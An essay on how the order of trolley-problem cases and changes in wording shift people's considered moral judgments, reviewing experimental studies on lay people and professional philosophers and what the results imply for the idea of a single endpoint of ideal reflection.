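# How case order and argument change considered moral judgments, and what this implies for ideal reflection

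## Considered judgments and the idea of an endpoint of reflection

People's verdicts on moral cases depend partly on the order in which they see the cases. Arguments also change those verdicts, whether a person or a language model supplies them. These shifts matter to philosophers because, on one influential account, the right moral view for a person is the one she would settle on if she reflected well. This account requires good reflection to lead her to a single view. If accidents along the way can leave the same person with different final views, the account may not identify any view as the right one.

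Suppose that Clara, who has never heard of trolley problems, reads two cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. Clara thinks diverting it is acceptable. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. She thinks that is wrong, and when she compares her answers she concludes that the cases differ morally. Now suppose she reads Push first. She again thinks pushing is wrong, but Switch then looks to her like another way of killing one person to save five, so she judges it wrong too and concludes that the cases are morally alike.

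The example of Clara simplifies a pattern found in groups. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, describes the pattern in much these terms, drawing on experiments he ran with the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Because a person can read a case for the first time only once, the experimenters gave different people the cases in different orders and compared the groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups do not, on their own, accurately estimate the size of such effects. They looked for shifts within the same people, and their results still strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

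### Switch, Push and Drop

In a case called Drop, a bystander pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops the hiker into the boxcar's path. The hiker's body stops the boxcar, as in Push, but the bystander touches no one, just as in Switch. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees to rate the act in Switch and in either Push or Drop, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Push averaged 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Physical contact and the use of a person's body each seem to make an act look worse, by roughly the same amount.

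Philosophers who think that Switch and Push really differ often appeal to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The death is a side effect if the rescue would still work without the person who dies. In Switch it would, because the boxcar would roll harmlessly down the side-track. In Push and Drop it would not, because nothing would stop the boxcar, so the death is the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence and describes stricter Catholic versions, which forbid killing an innocent person as a means altogether and allow a fatal side effect only when the good at stake is weighty enough.

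The Clara who thinks the cases differ can cite the Doctrine, and the Clara who thinks them alike has a reason to reject it. But the Doctrine may not guide ordinary verdicts. It fits the pattern of answers fairly well, yet people almost never mention it when they explain their verdicts, as Lombrozo (2009) notes in reviewing earlier studies.

### Considered judgments and what moves them

A considered judgment is a moral verdict that someone gives with care, adequate information and no evident distortion, as opposed to a first reaction. The political philosopher John Rawls made the notion central. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) required that the judge have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, look carefully into the facts, and feel certain. It also required that competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times, and it excluded hypothetical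 cases entirely, so nothing Clara says about boxcars would count. Rawls's later conditions, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, are looser. A person should be able to reach the right decision, want to reach it, and be in circumstances that allow it, such as not being frightened or upset. Clara meets all of these conditions on both afternoons.

If the definition of a considered judgment requires stability, a verdict that flips with the order of cases does not count as one, and the worry is then how many verdicts remain. If the definition does not require stability, both of Clara's verdicts on Switch enter her reflection with equal standing, and nothing in either verdict shows what produced it.

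An order effect is a difference in verdicts on the same cases caused only by the order in which they are presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that training in philosophy seems to offer no protection against it. A framing effect is a difference in verdicts caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts of the case the same. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe 2025) retells the standard example, from a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option when the programmes are described this way, but prefer the gamble when the same programmes are described by how many people will die. In Schwitzgebel and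 Cushman's versions, 83 percent of academics without a philosophy degree chose the gamble under the wording about deaths, against 43 percent under the wording about lives saved.

Whether the facts stay the same is debatable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so the two descriptions would differ in substance and a change of choice could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect wherever a case appears in the questionnaire. In their data, the effect was weaker for cases shown second, where answers moved towards those that the opposite wording produced when shown first.

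Persuasion is a change of view that someone brings about by offering reasons, information or an appeal. If Clara learns that an argument moved her, she can look at it again and decide whether it was any good, whereas an order effect seems to leave her nothing to re-examine. However, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless proposed that reading Push first may make it more salient that flipping the switch is an action, while reading Switch first may make it more salient that the bystander only diverts a threat. If so, each order draws attention to something true, and the shift comes less from a mistake than from seeing the same act in two incomplete ways.

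### Why moral philosophy leans on verdicts about cases

Philosophers usually compare moral principles by checking what each implies about particular cases. The principle that one should always save the greater number implies that the bystander should push the hiker, but most people judge that he should not. A philosopher can respond by abandoning the principle, by amending it with something like the Doctrine of the Double Effect, or by keeping it because it is otherwise attractive and accepting that the bystander should push. Whichever she chooses, she has treated the common verdict as evidence. W. D. Ross called such verdicts the "data of ethics", and *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow 2017) describes them as often the primary source of evidence for and against moral theories. Rawls added in 1951 that the verdicts must not come from applying the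 principle under test, since the test would then be circular. Some intuitionists in Ross's tradition rely instead on judgments about which facts count for or against an act. They might concede that verdicts on Switch are unstable and still hold that causing a death always counts against an act.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and case verdicts to each other until they fit. Any principle or verdict can be revised, so one bad verdict need not do lasting harm. But verdicts prompt most of the revisions, and two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct.

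### The view that ideal reflection would reach

Ideal reflection is the reflection a person would carry out with full information, sound reasoning and enough time, and its endpoint is the moral view they would settle on. Some philosophers define the right moral view as that endpoint. On this definition, "pushing the hiker is wrong" means roughly that Clara would still condemn it after taking in every relevant fact and argument. The definition is appealing because it keeps her present ignorance and mood from settling the matter, and it doesn't require moral facts that hold independently of every judge. David Hume had an earlier, related idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought that people agree in their moral judgments because they can all imagine themselves taking an impartial point of view. Later philosophers used such standpoints to justify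 principles rather than to explain agreement.

The definition works only if "the view Clara would reach" describes one view. This matters less to a moral realist, who treats careful reflection as evidence about moral facts that exist independently of it. If reflection led to two conflicting endpoints, the realist could conclude that at least one contains an error, but someone who defines rightness by the endpoint would have no further fact to appeal to. Rawls allowed that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect where that person ends up.

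That last possibility is path dependence, in which the endpoint of a process depends on the order of its steps. Underdetermination means that the rules of ideal reflection permit more than one endpoint. The two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If the rules prescribed a single order for considering cases, a path-dependent process would still have one endpoint. And if several combinations of principles and verdicts fit together equally well, rules that demand only a good fit would permit all of them, whatever order Clara considered the cases in.

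### Noise, passing bias and lasting change

When someone's verdict shifts, the shift may be random noise, a passing bias or a lasting move to a different view.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each person saw the cases in the same order both times. Ratings changed in 49 percent of the comparisons, and in 14 percent they crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, switching between saying that the agent should act and saying that he should not. Some of these people may have reconsidered and found reasons, though Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports that reasoned changes of mind do not easily explain shifts of this sort. Because a change in one person's answer proves little, experimenters assign people to conditions at random,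 since random variation pushes ratings in both directions and largely cancels out in a big group.

A passing bias pushes verdicts one way only while its cause is at work. Clara's harsh verdict on Switch would be a passing bias if it faded within a week, or once somebody told her about the two orders. Reflection can in principle correct for it, because a well-informed person would know about order effects. Knobe interprets framing effects differently. He thinks a person can hold several intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another, just as a visual illusion persists after one knows that it is an illusion. If he is right, waiting will not help. The person has to decide which intuition to give up, and she cannot work out which from the effect itself.

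A lasting move is a change in judgment that outlives its cause and that the person stands by. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the trolley cases famous, first defended diverting the trolley but argued in 2008 that a bystander ought not to do it. Only a lasting move directly threatens the idea of a single endpoint, because only it could remain when reflection is complete. Noise and passing bias can threaten that idea indirectly, if someone adopts a principle under their influence and keeps it afterwards. In the 2012 experiments, 62 percent of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first, but the same researchers did not find this difference when they tested for it again in 2015.

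### How researchers measure a shift

Most trolley experiments collect verdicts on a rating scale and compare averages. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, people who read Switch first gave diverting the boxcar an average rating of 3.2, while people who read it second gave it 4.2, on the other side of the neutral midpoint of 4.

A person gives two cases an equivalence rating by scoring them the same, as Clara does if she marks both Push and Switch as 5. When Switch came first, 24 percent of people scored Push and Switch equally, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46 percent when Switch came first and 70 percent when Drop came first. This measure bears closely on the Doctrine, which says that the cases differ, and it does not depend on how harshly someone uses the scale. But it loses information, because a person who admires both acts counts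 the same as one who abhors both.

Studies of persuasion often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The percentage-point effect is the treated group's average rating minus the control group's. If people who read an argument average 56 and people who did not average 50, the effect is 6 points.

Researchers use Cohen's d to compare studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The one-point shift on Switch came to d = 0.62, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who read Switch second would judge it more harshly than about 73 percent of those who read it first. Andow cites a rule of thumb that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

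Persistence is the share of an immediate change that is still measurable at a later date. If an argument moves people 10 points on the day and 4 of those points remain a month later, persistence is 40 percent. Measuring it requires a second round of questions at the later date. The trolley questionnaire collected all its verdicts in one sitting, so its results can't show whether the order effect lasted even until the next day.

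### How far judgments move, and what better reflection would do

Whether the shifts leave the endpoint of ideal reflection open depends on how far considered judgments move and whether the moves would survive better reflection. Experiments are much better suited to measuring how far judgments move than to showing whether the moves would survive. To answer that question, we have to ask what the two Claras would say after each had seen the cases in both orders, learned how order affects people, and thought it over for as long as she liked.

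The available tests fall far short of ideal reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to weigh arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. When a reader of the 2012 post suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel answered that this might well shrink the effects, or might enlarge them by making people keener to appear consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, it might be for the wrong kind of reason.

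## How the order of cases changes moral verdicts

If Clara judges Push first, her harsh verdict, or whatever produced it, still affects her judgment of Switch. Approving of Switch first does not soften her verdict on Push, which is as harsh as if she had never read Switch. In most experiments, the harsh verdict influences the mild one but not the reverse. Psychologists disagree about why, which matters for ideal reflection because a careful person would set aside a lingering emotion but keep a real lesson from the first case.

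### Experiments with lay people

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people short series of dilemmas. Half of the people started with the act the researchers expected to get the most agreement, and half with the act they expected to get the least. Everyone rated each act from −5 to +5. One series combined the standard trolley case with two medical cases, in which scanning a healthy person's brain, or cutting out his organs, would kill him and save five dying people. Another contained only trolley cases, and a third contained five dilemmas of different kinds. The researchers concluded that order affected the answers in the series of trolley cases but had no major effect in the other two.

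Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, re-examined these results case by case and found a more regular pattern. In the medical series, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the two medical cases barely changed. In the trolley series, order changed the ratings of diverting the trolley and of pressing a button that makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run over a person there, but not of pushing someone off the bridge. Order clearly changed the rating of only one of the five mixed dilemmas, which scored lower when it followed a case that people liked less. So people seemed to change their ratings only of acts they tended to approve of, and only after an act they approved of less.

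Wiegmann and colleagues found this pattern by looking through data that had already been collected, which makes it easy to see regularities that are not there. But other studies gave similar results. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello reported in 2008 that 94 percent of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first, against 78 percent when they had just judged the footbridge case, a version of Push. Acceptance of pushing was 46 to 48 percent in either order. Lombrozo (2009), while studying people's explicit moral commitments, found that people judged diverting the trolley less permissible after the push case than before it, but she did not pursue the result. The philosopher Alistair Norcross noticed that most students in his classes permit diverting the trolley if he asks about it first, and noticeably fewer do if he starts with the surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs.

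For their own experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues recruited 50 people at the University of Göttingen. In each of five cases, a man called Karl can save three railway workers from a runaway train, but one stranger will die if he does. Participants rated whether Karl should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). The cases ran from Push, through a trapdoor case like Drop and two further variants, to Switch, ordered so that neighbouring cases differed as little as possible. Half the participants went from Push to Switch and half went the other way. Another 100 people had each rated just one case, as a baseline.

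| Case | Rated alone | Switch first, Push last | Push first, Switch last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The average rating for Switch was 1.4 points lower when people judged it last than when they judged it first, which moved it across the middle of the scale. Thirty-two percent of those who judged Switch first opposed diverting the train, compared with 68 percent of those who judged it last. Of the 25 people who began with Push, 20 rejected it, and only three of those 20 went on to approve of Switch. Of the 17 people who began by approving of Switch, 11 went on to reject Push.

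The shift on Switch is about d = 0.95, which is large, but with 25 people in each group the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5. The table also shows how rough the figures are, because 15 percent of the baseline group opposed diverting the train, compared with 32 percent of the people who began the series with Switch, even though neither group had read another case beforehand.

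Wiegmann and colleagues think the effect was so strong because each case differed so little from the one before. If pushing a man is wrong, opening a trapdoor under him looks wrong too, and no later case is obviously different from the last. This is plausible, but they did not vary the size of the differences, and they recommended that someone do so. Small differences also cannot explain why the influence runs in only one direction, because people who started with Switch saw the same cases in reverse order and most of them changed their answer along the way.

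The basic result has since held up in larger samples. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, asked 162 people online about Switch and Push only. Those who read Push first were less willing to divert the train (d = 0.60), but order did not affect ratings of Push. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment in the paper, with a shift of d = 0.69 on Switch.

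### Emotion, causal structure and consistency

The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the asymmetry to emotion. On his dual-process theory, automatic feelings produce the verdict that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits produces the opposite verdict. Brain imaging by Greene's group found that cases like Push activate regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. On this account, a person who reads Push first still feels the aversion when she reaches Switch, whereas a person who reads Switch first calculates, but that calculation does not prevent the aversion when she reaches Push.

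In 2014, Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a different account, based on research into how people interpret ambiguous images. They treat each case as a causal diagram. In Push, a single chain runs from the push to a death, which stops the train and saves the five. In Switch, the lever has two separate effects, diverting the train from the five and sending it towards the one. Somebody who reads Switch first attends to the path that ends in five people saved. Somebody who has just read Push has been attending to a path from the agent's act to a death, so she notices the similar path in Switch and judges pulling the lever more harshly. Reading Switch first doesn't have a similar effect on Push, because the path from the act to the rescue in Switch bypasses the death, and Push has no such path.

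Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a case to test the two accounts. Someone saves five people by pushing them off the track, and the train runs on and kills a person further down who had been safe. On their theory, this case and Push should not affect each other, because neither diagram fits onto the other. If lingering emotion caused order effects, Push should still make verdicts on the next case harsher. They found no order effect. Mihailov and colleagues accept the result but point out that it is a single example.

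The third explanation is that people want to be consistent with what they have already said. Someone who has just said that Karl must not kill one person to save three may feel awkward saying a minute later that he may. This alone doesn't explain the asymmetry, because someone who has approved of Switch should feel just as awkward about condemning Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but rarely permissions. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives has a reason ready, for example, but doesn't prepare one for letting the child breathe. So the person who condemns Push may form a rough principle, such as that one must not kill an innocent person, and apply it to the cases that follow, while the person who approves of Switch forms no principle to apply. The researchers offer this as speculation and add that it may work together with emotion,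 since a principle might carry over only when a strong feeling backs it.

Mihailov and colleagues tried to separate the accounts by making the cases less emotional. They began by replacing Push with the trapdoor version, in which nobody touches the victim. Among 168 people, the gap between the two cases was larger when Switch came first (d = 0.52) than when the trapdoor case came first (d = 0.24). They count this as evidence against the emotional account. The evidence is weak, because order made no statistically significant difference to judgments of either case taken separately, and because a trapdoor death is still disturbing. We would also expect a smaller effect than with Push if the emotional account were right. The researchers reply that judgments of the two cases start out closer together, so there is less room for either to change. On this experiment alone, both readings are reasonable.

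They also replaced the victims with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to run into five cups, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will break one. In the other, a toy truck is heading for the cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in Switch and Push, but a broken cup matters far less than a death. When 333 people judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, they thought throwing broke it more clearly than diverting did (d = 0.38), and order made no difference. Another 311 people judged what the person should do, and order affected both cases. They approved of diverting less if they had read about throwing first (d = 0.45), and of throwing more if they had read about diverting first (d = 0.27).

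Neither explanation fits this result well. Emotion cannot explain a transfer between teacups. The causal account predicts a transfer in only one direction, and it also predicts one for the question about the rule, where there was none. Mihailov and colleagues still conclude that their results on the whole support the causal account, and they suggest that causal paths matter less to people when the thing sacrificed has little moral standing. That seems generous to the theory, since its main attraction was that it explained the asymmetry from structure alone, and here the asymmetry disappeared although the structure was unchanged. To check whether the question about rules was responsible, they also asked people about human victims and the rule against killing. Reading Push first made people somewhat more inclined to say that diverting the train broke the rule, though the result fell just short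 of significance (p = 0.053).

A simpler explanation fits most of these findings. The second verdict shifts towards the first, and it shifts further the less firmly the person holds it. Most people have firm views about shoving a man off a bridge, weaker ones about the lever, and even weaker ones about teacups, so the verdict on Push stays the same while the verdicts on Switch and both teacup cases shift. If this is right, emotion would explain why the verdict on Push resists influence, but it would not carry over to Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues similarly suggest that a strong feeling may anchor the verdict on Push. This explanation does not cover the null result on the household rule, and nobody has tested it directly against the causal account. Mihailov and colleagues regard the two-way effect as a puzzle and call for a replication before theorists build on it.

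If a two-way effect is real, an official could make a doubtful proposal more likely to be approved by presenting it right after one that nearly everyone accepts.

### The size of the shifts, and the verdicts that hardly move

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects, including order effects, make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody is justified in holding one without a supporting argument. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that this depends on how often a frame decides the verdict, which she tried to estimate. If 90 percent of people call an act right in one order and 20 percent do in the other, about 70 percent would have answered differently had the order been different. In a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people judged a man who sells a used car and lies to the buyer about a known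 defect. Among those who first read the version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent rated the lie as worse if the buyer was a friend. Among those who read the friend version first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that order decided the verdict for 22 percent.

She did this for every suitable study she knew of, and most of the effects in her table come from case order. Across the thirty statistically significant effects, order or wording decided an average of about 20 percent of verdicts. The share of verdicts that would have been the same either way ranged from 60 to 96 percent, and three of the four figures below 70 percent came from Wiegmann and colleagues, whose small sample she distrusts. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief with a 45 percent chance of error is not justified. The 20 percent average is well below that, and she thinks it is probably low enough to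 justify a belief that further argument could still overturn, though she admits that her intuitions about where the line falls are weak.

Demaree-Cotton's method undercounts the people whose verdicts depend on order if some of them move against the trend. People who move in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so if 88 percent give a verdict in one order and 66 percent in the other, the share whose verdict depends on order could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), including Sinnott-Armstrong, similarly argue that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's verdict would flip, and that it hides how much people and types of case vary. Demaree-Cotton had already conceded part of this, since her figures cannot show whether everyone is swayed a fifth of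 the time or a fifth of people are swayed every time.

McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared descriptions in terms of gains, such as lives saved, with descriptions in terms of losses, such as lives lost. It therefore covers wording but not case order. In experiments that gave different wordings to different people, the pooled effect was d = 0.50, which puts the average person given one wording beyond 69 percent of those given the other. Small studies with small effects were suspiciously rare, and an unusual number of results were right at the threshold of significance. This suggests publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. When the researchers filled in the 93 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to d = 0.22, which lowers the 69 percent to 59 percent.

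The 0.22 figure suggests how much the older order studies, with a few dozen people each, may exaggerate, but it is not the size of order effects. Mihailov and colleagues used larger groups and still found shifts on Switch of 0.60 and 0.69. The influence of Push on Switch is therefore probably as large as the early studies found, or not much smaller. The size of order effects across moral cases in general is much less clear.

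Some verdicts hardly change with the order of cases. The best-documented example is the verdict on pushing a person to his death, and verdicts on the medical killings in the 1996 study were similarly stable. In the data that Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected in 2012, 20 percent of people outside academia thought that two people who do the same thing should receive different punishments if chance leads to different outcomes, and the figure was the same in both orders. Demaree-Cotton expects everyday convictions to be firmer still, though she notes that confirming this would take further research. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake, and most experiments on moral judgment use strange dilemmas on which people have neither.

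She also raises the possibility that order only ever makes people stricter about acts they would otherwise permit. That would limit the harm, because order would never lead anyone to permit something monstrous. But the teacup results are an exception, and strictness can also do harm, since a bystander who wrongly leaves the lever alone lets four more people die than he needed to.

The verdicts that do move include several that philosophers use to choose between principles, such as those on the Loop case. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track curves back towards the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. The death is therefore a means, as in Push, although the act looks like the one in Switch, and so people's verdicts on Loop are a test of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In a 2012 study by Liao, Wiegmann, Alexander and Vong, which Demaree-Cotton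 includes, 56 percent of those who had just read Push denied that redirecting the trolley in Loop was permissible, against 34 percent of those who had just read Switch. An average stability of 80 percent therefore doesn't show that the verdicts used to choose between principles are stable.

Andow ran three experiments, with 320, 246 and 300 people, to test whether order also changes judgments about what counts for or against an act, the kind of judgment that intuitionists in Ross's tradition rely on. Participants rated claims, for example that saving the five counts in favour of diverting the trolley, either before or after reading a case in which someone pushes a bystander off a bridge by hand. Andow concludes that order has at most minor effects on such judgments, and that critics now carry the burden of proof. His third experiment, which had the clearest wording, does not fit that conclusion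 very well. In it, 93 percent of those who read Switch first agreed that saving five people is at least one moral reason to push the button, compared with 75 percent of those who read about the bridge first. That 18-point gap is slightly larger than the one Lanteri and colleagues found for the overall verdict.

Andow's participants also disagreed surprisingly often with statements that intuitionists consider self-evident, and in one condition a third of them denied that causing a death counts against an act. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that they had misread the question as asking for an overall verdict. He reran two of the experiments with added wording to prevent this, and agreement rose to about 90 percent, the same rate at which people correctly answered a simple puzzle about who is the shortest of three men. Misreading therefore explains much of the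 disagreement. It has less bearing on order effects, since people who agree that a consideration counts may still feel it more or less strongly depending on what they have just read.

### How much verdicts vary on their own

Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often people change their answers for no reason. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested people on the same cases a week later, 14 percent of the paired ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. Subtracting this from Demaree-Cotton's 20 percent would understate the effect of order, because the 14 percent counts crossings in both directions, while the 20 percent is what remains after movements in opposite directions cancel out. Random changes of mind mostly cancel out when researchers compare groups, so the order effect is in addition to them.

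The retest result weakens the reassuring half of Demaree-Cotton's estimate, that people would have given 80 percent of their verdicts in either order. Some of those people would have answered differently a week later with nothing changed, so a verdict that doesn't depend on order may still be unstable.

The baseline matters even more when an experimenter shows one person both orders on different days, which is the obvious way to find out who is susceptible, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. The experimenter would need a second group that saw the same order twice, and would count only the changes beyond that group's rate as an effect of order.

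### Whether an order effect can be a form of learning

Horne and Livengood dispute the assumption behind all of this, that a shift caused by order is a mistake. They argue that a first case can be evidence about the second, so some order effects are simply learning. In the usual design, people who judge Switch second have already thought about another case, while those who judge it first have not. Similarly, a juror may think differently after hearing a second witness, and no one concludes that jurors are unreliable. Wiegmann and colleagues define an order effect as any difference between judging a case alone and judging it straight after another, which cannot distinguish a distorting influence from an informative one.

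Learning and bias lead to different predictions, but most of these experiments did not collect the data needed to tell them apart. Two people who have learned from the same cases should reach the same verdicts whatever the order, provided that they can go back and revise. The Göttingen participants who judged Switch first gave it 4.08 on average. If the others learned something about Switch from Push, these participants should learn it too once they reach Push. Asked about Switch again at the end, they should lower their ratings towards the other group's 2.68, or the two groups should meet somewhere in between. If the low rating is a bias caused by whichever case came first, the gap should remain. Wiegmann and colleagues ran the series on a computer partly so that participants could not change earlier answers, which was a sensible precaution but meant that the experiment could not settle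 the question. The retest study cannot settle it either, because each person saw the cases in the same order both times.

Because participants can't change earlier answers, even good learners would produce different equivalence ratings in the two orders. Someone who sees Push first and decides that the cases are alike can still lower her rating of Switch to match. Someone who sees Switch first and reaches the same conclusion has already submitted her rating of Switch, so she could match the two only by approving of Push. More people do rate the cases the same when Push comes first, but this isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

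Questions asked at the end, when both groups have read everything, come closest to testing whether order effects reflect bias or learning. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 data, philosophers' support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect still depended on the order in which they had read the cases, which suggests bias, but the difference did not appear again in 2015. The teacup results also count against learning. Most people approved of both acts to begin with, and it is hard to say what they could have learned about diverting a toy train from judging the throwing of a cup, yet each verdict moved towards the other.

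The asymmetry between Push and Switch does not settle whether people are learning well from the cases. A learner who is surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting is right should revise her view of Switch and keep her view of Push. Whether this is good learning depends on whether her confidence is justified. Someone who agrees with Greene that an automatic alarm produces the verdict on Push will think she has drawn the wrong lesson. Someone who thinks the alarm responds to a real wrong, such as using a person as a tool, will think she has learned something about Switch from Push. The order experiments cannot settle this disagreement because it is a moral one.

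An earlier task can change a later verdict in a way that few people would call a bias. In veil-of-ignorance reasoning, which Rawls made famous, people choose without knowing which of those affected they will turn out to be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had people think through a dilemma in this way and then judge the ordinary version of it. Those who had done the exercise gave more weight to the greater good afterwards, in the footbridge case as well as in a medical dilemma, a choice between charities and a question about self-driving cars. Like an order effect, the shift depends on what a person did just before answering. Unlike the order effects above, it changed the verdict on pushing, which reading Switch first does not change. The researchers report that neither anchoring on an earlier answer nor generic perspective-taking explains the shift.

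Unlike a first trolley case, the exercise gives a person a reason she can state. She can say that she would want the five saved if she had five chances in six of being one of them, and then ask whether that is a good argument. Critics would answer that it isn't, because a sensible bet on one's own survival may have little to do with what one person is permitted to do to another. Clara could weigh that objection and either keep her new verdict or give it up.

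## Order effects among professional philosophers

Clara had never heard of trolley problems, and most people in the experiments described so far probably hadn't either. Moral philosophers teach these cases every year, and some have published on them. If the order of the cases didn't affect their verdicts, order effects would mostly be a problem for beginners, and we could expect years of careful thought to remove them.

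### The expertise defence

The expertise defence is the claim that trained philosophers' verdicts on cases are free of the distortions that psychologists find in lay people's. If it is right, experiments on lay people give philosophers no reason to stop testing principles against their own verdicts. Kirk Ludwig defends the claim by comparing philosophers to mathematicians. Ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series, but nobody distrusts mathematicians because of that. Other defenders say that training teaches people to notice ambiguity in a case and to see which details matter.

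Critics doubt that philosophers get the kind of practice that produces expertise. A chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game, but a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case gets no such correction. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued along these lines in 2010, drawing on research into expertise in other fields. Skill in reasoning may not protect philosophers from order effects either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that philosophers do unusually well on a test of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers, but they also cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students.

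Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich point out that the defence needs philosophers' verdicts to differ from other people's and to be less open to irrelevant influences. Rini adds in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers might be experts without having better verdicts, if they make better use of the ones they have. A philosopher might be influenced in the same way as everyone else but recognise that some of her verdicts are unreliable and draw no conclusions from them. Testing this version of the defence requires looking at what philosophers do with their verdicts, such as which principles they go on to accept.

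### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Most of the philosophers came from well-regarded departments with doctoral programmes, and 91 of them had a PhD in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics. Some cases followed the pattern of Push and Switch. Others were about moral luck, where two people behave identically but, by chance, only one does harm. For example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. A third type contrasted doing harm, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person, with allowing it, such as failing to offer him one.

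In every group, more people gave a Push case and a Switch case the same score when Push came first. Outside academia, the share was 53 percent with Switch first and 68 percent with Push first. The corresponding figures were 55 and 71 percent for academics in other fields, 54 and 73 percent for philosophers, and 50 and 75 percent for ethicists. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the other two types of case, order also affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

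At the end, the researchers asked directly about the Doctrine of the Double Effect: whether killing one person as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than, or the same as saving several in a way that unavoidably kills one. They counted "worse" as endorsing the Doctrine. Among philosophers, 62 percent endorsed it if Switch had come first and 46 percent if Push had (p = .02). According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, the order of the moral luck cases seemed to matter too. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to tell cases apart, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both came in the order that encourages people to treat them alike. Among the ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

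The gap between 70 and 28 percent deserves more caution than the gap between 62 and 46. Moral luck is unrelated to the difference between a means and a side effect, and the researchers had not predicted that the order of the luck cases would affect support for the Doctrine. An experiment with several cases, groups and principles can easily produce a surprising difference by chance. The results were also inconsistent, since philosophers' support shifted for the Doctrine and for a principle about moral luck, but not for a principle about doing and allowing harm, and non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later described all these results as tentative evidence.

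Schwitzgebel suggested that philosophers are skilled less at applying stable principles to cases than at finding principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases has already influenced. The order also affected lay people's verdicts, but he suspects that many of them did not connect an abstract question about means and side effects with the boxcars they had read about much earlier.

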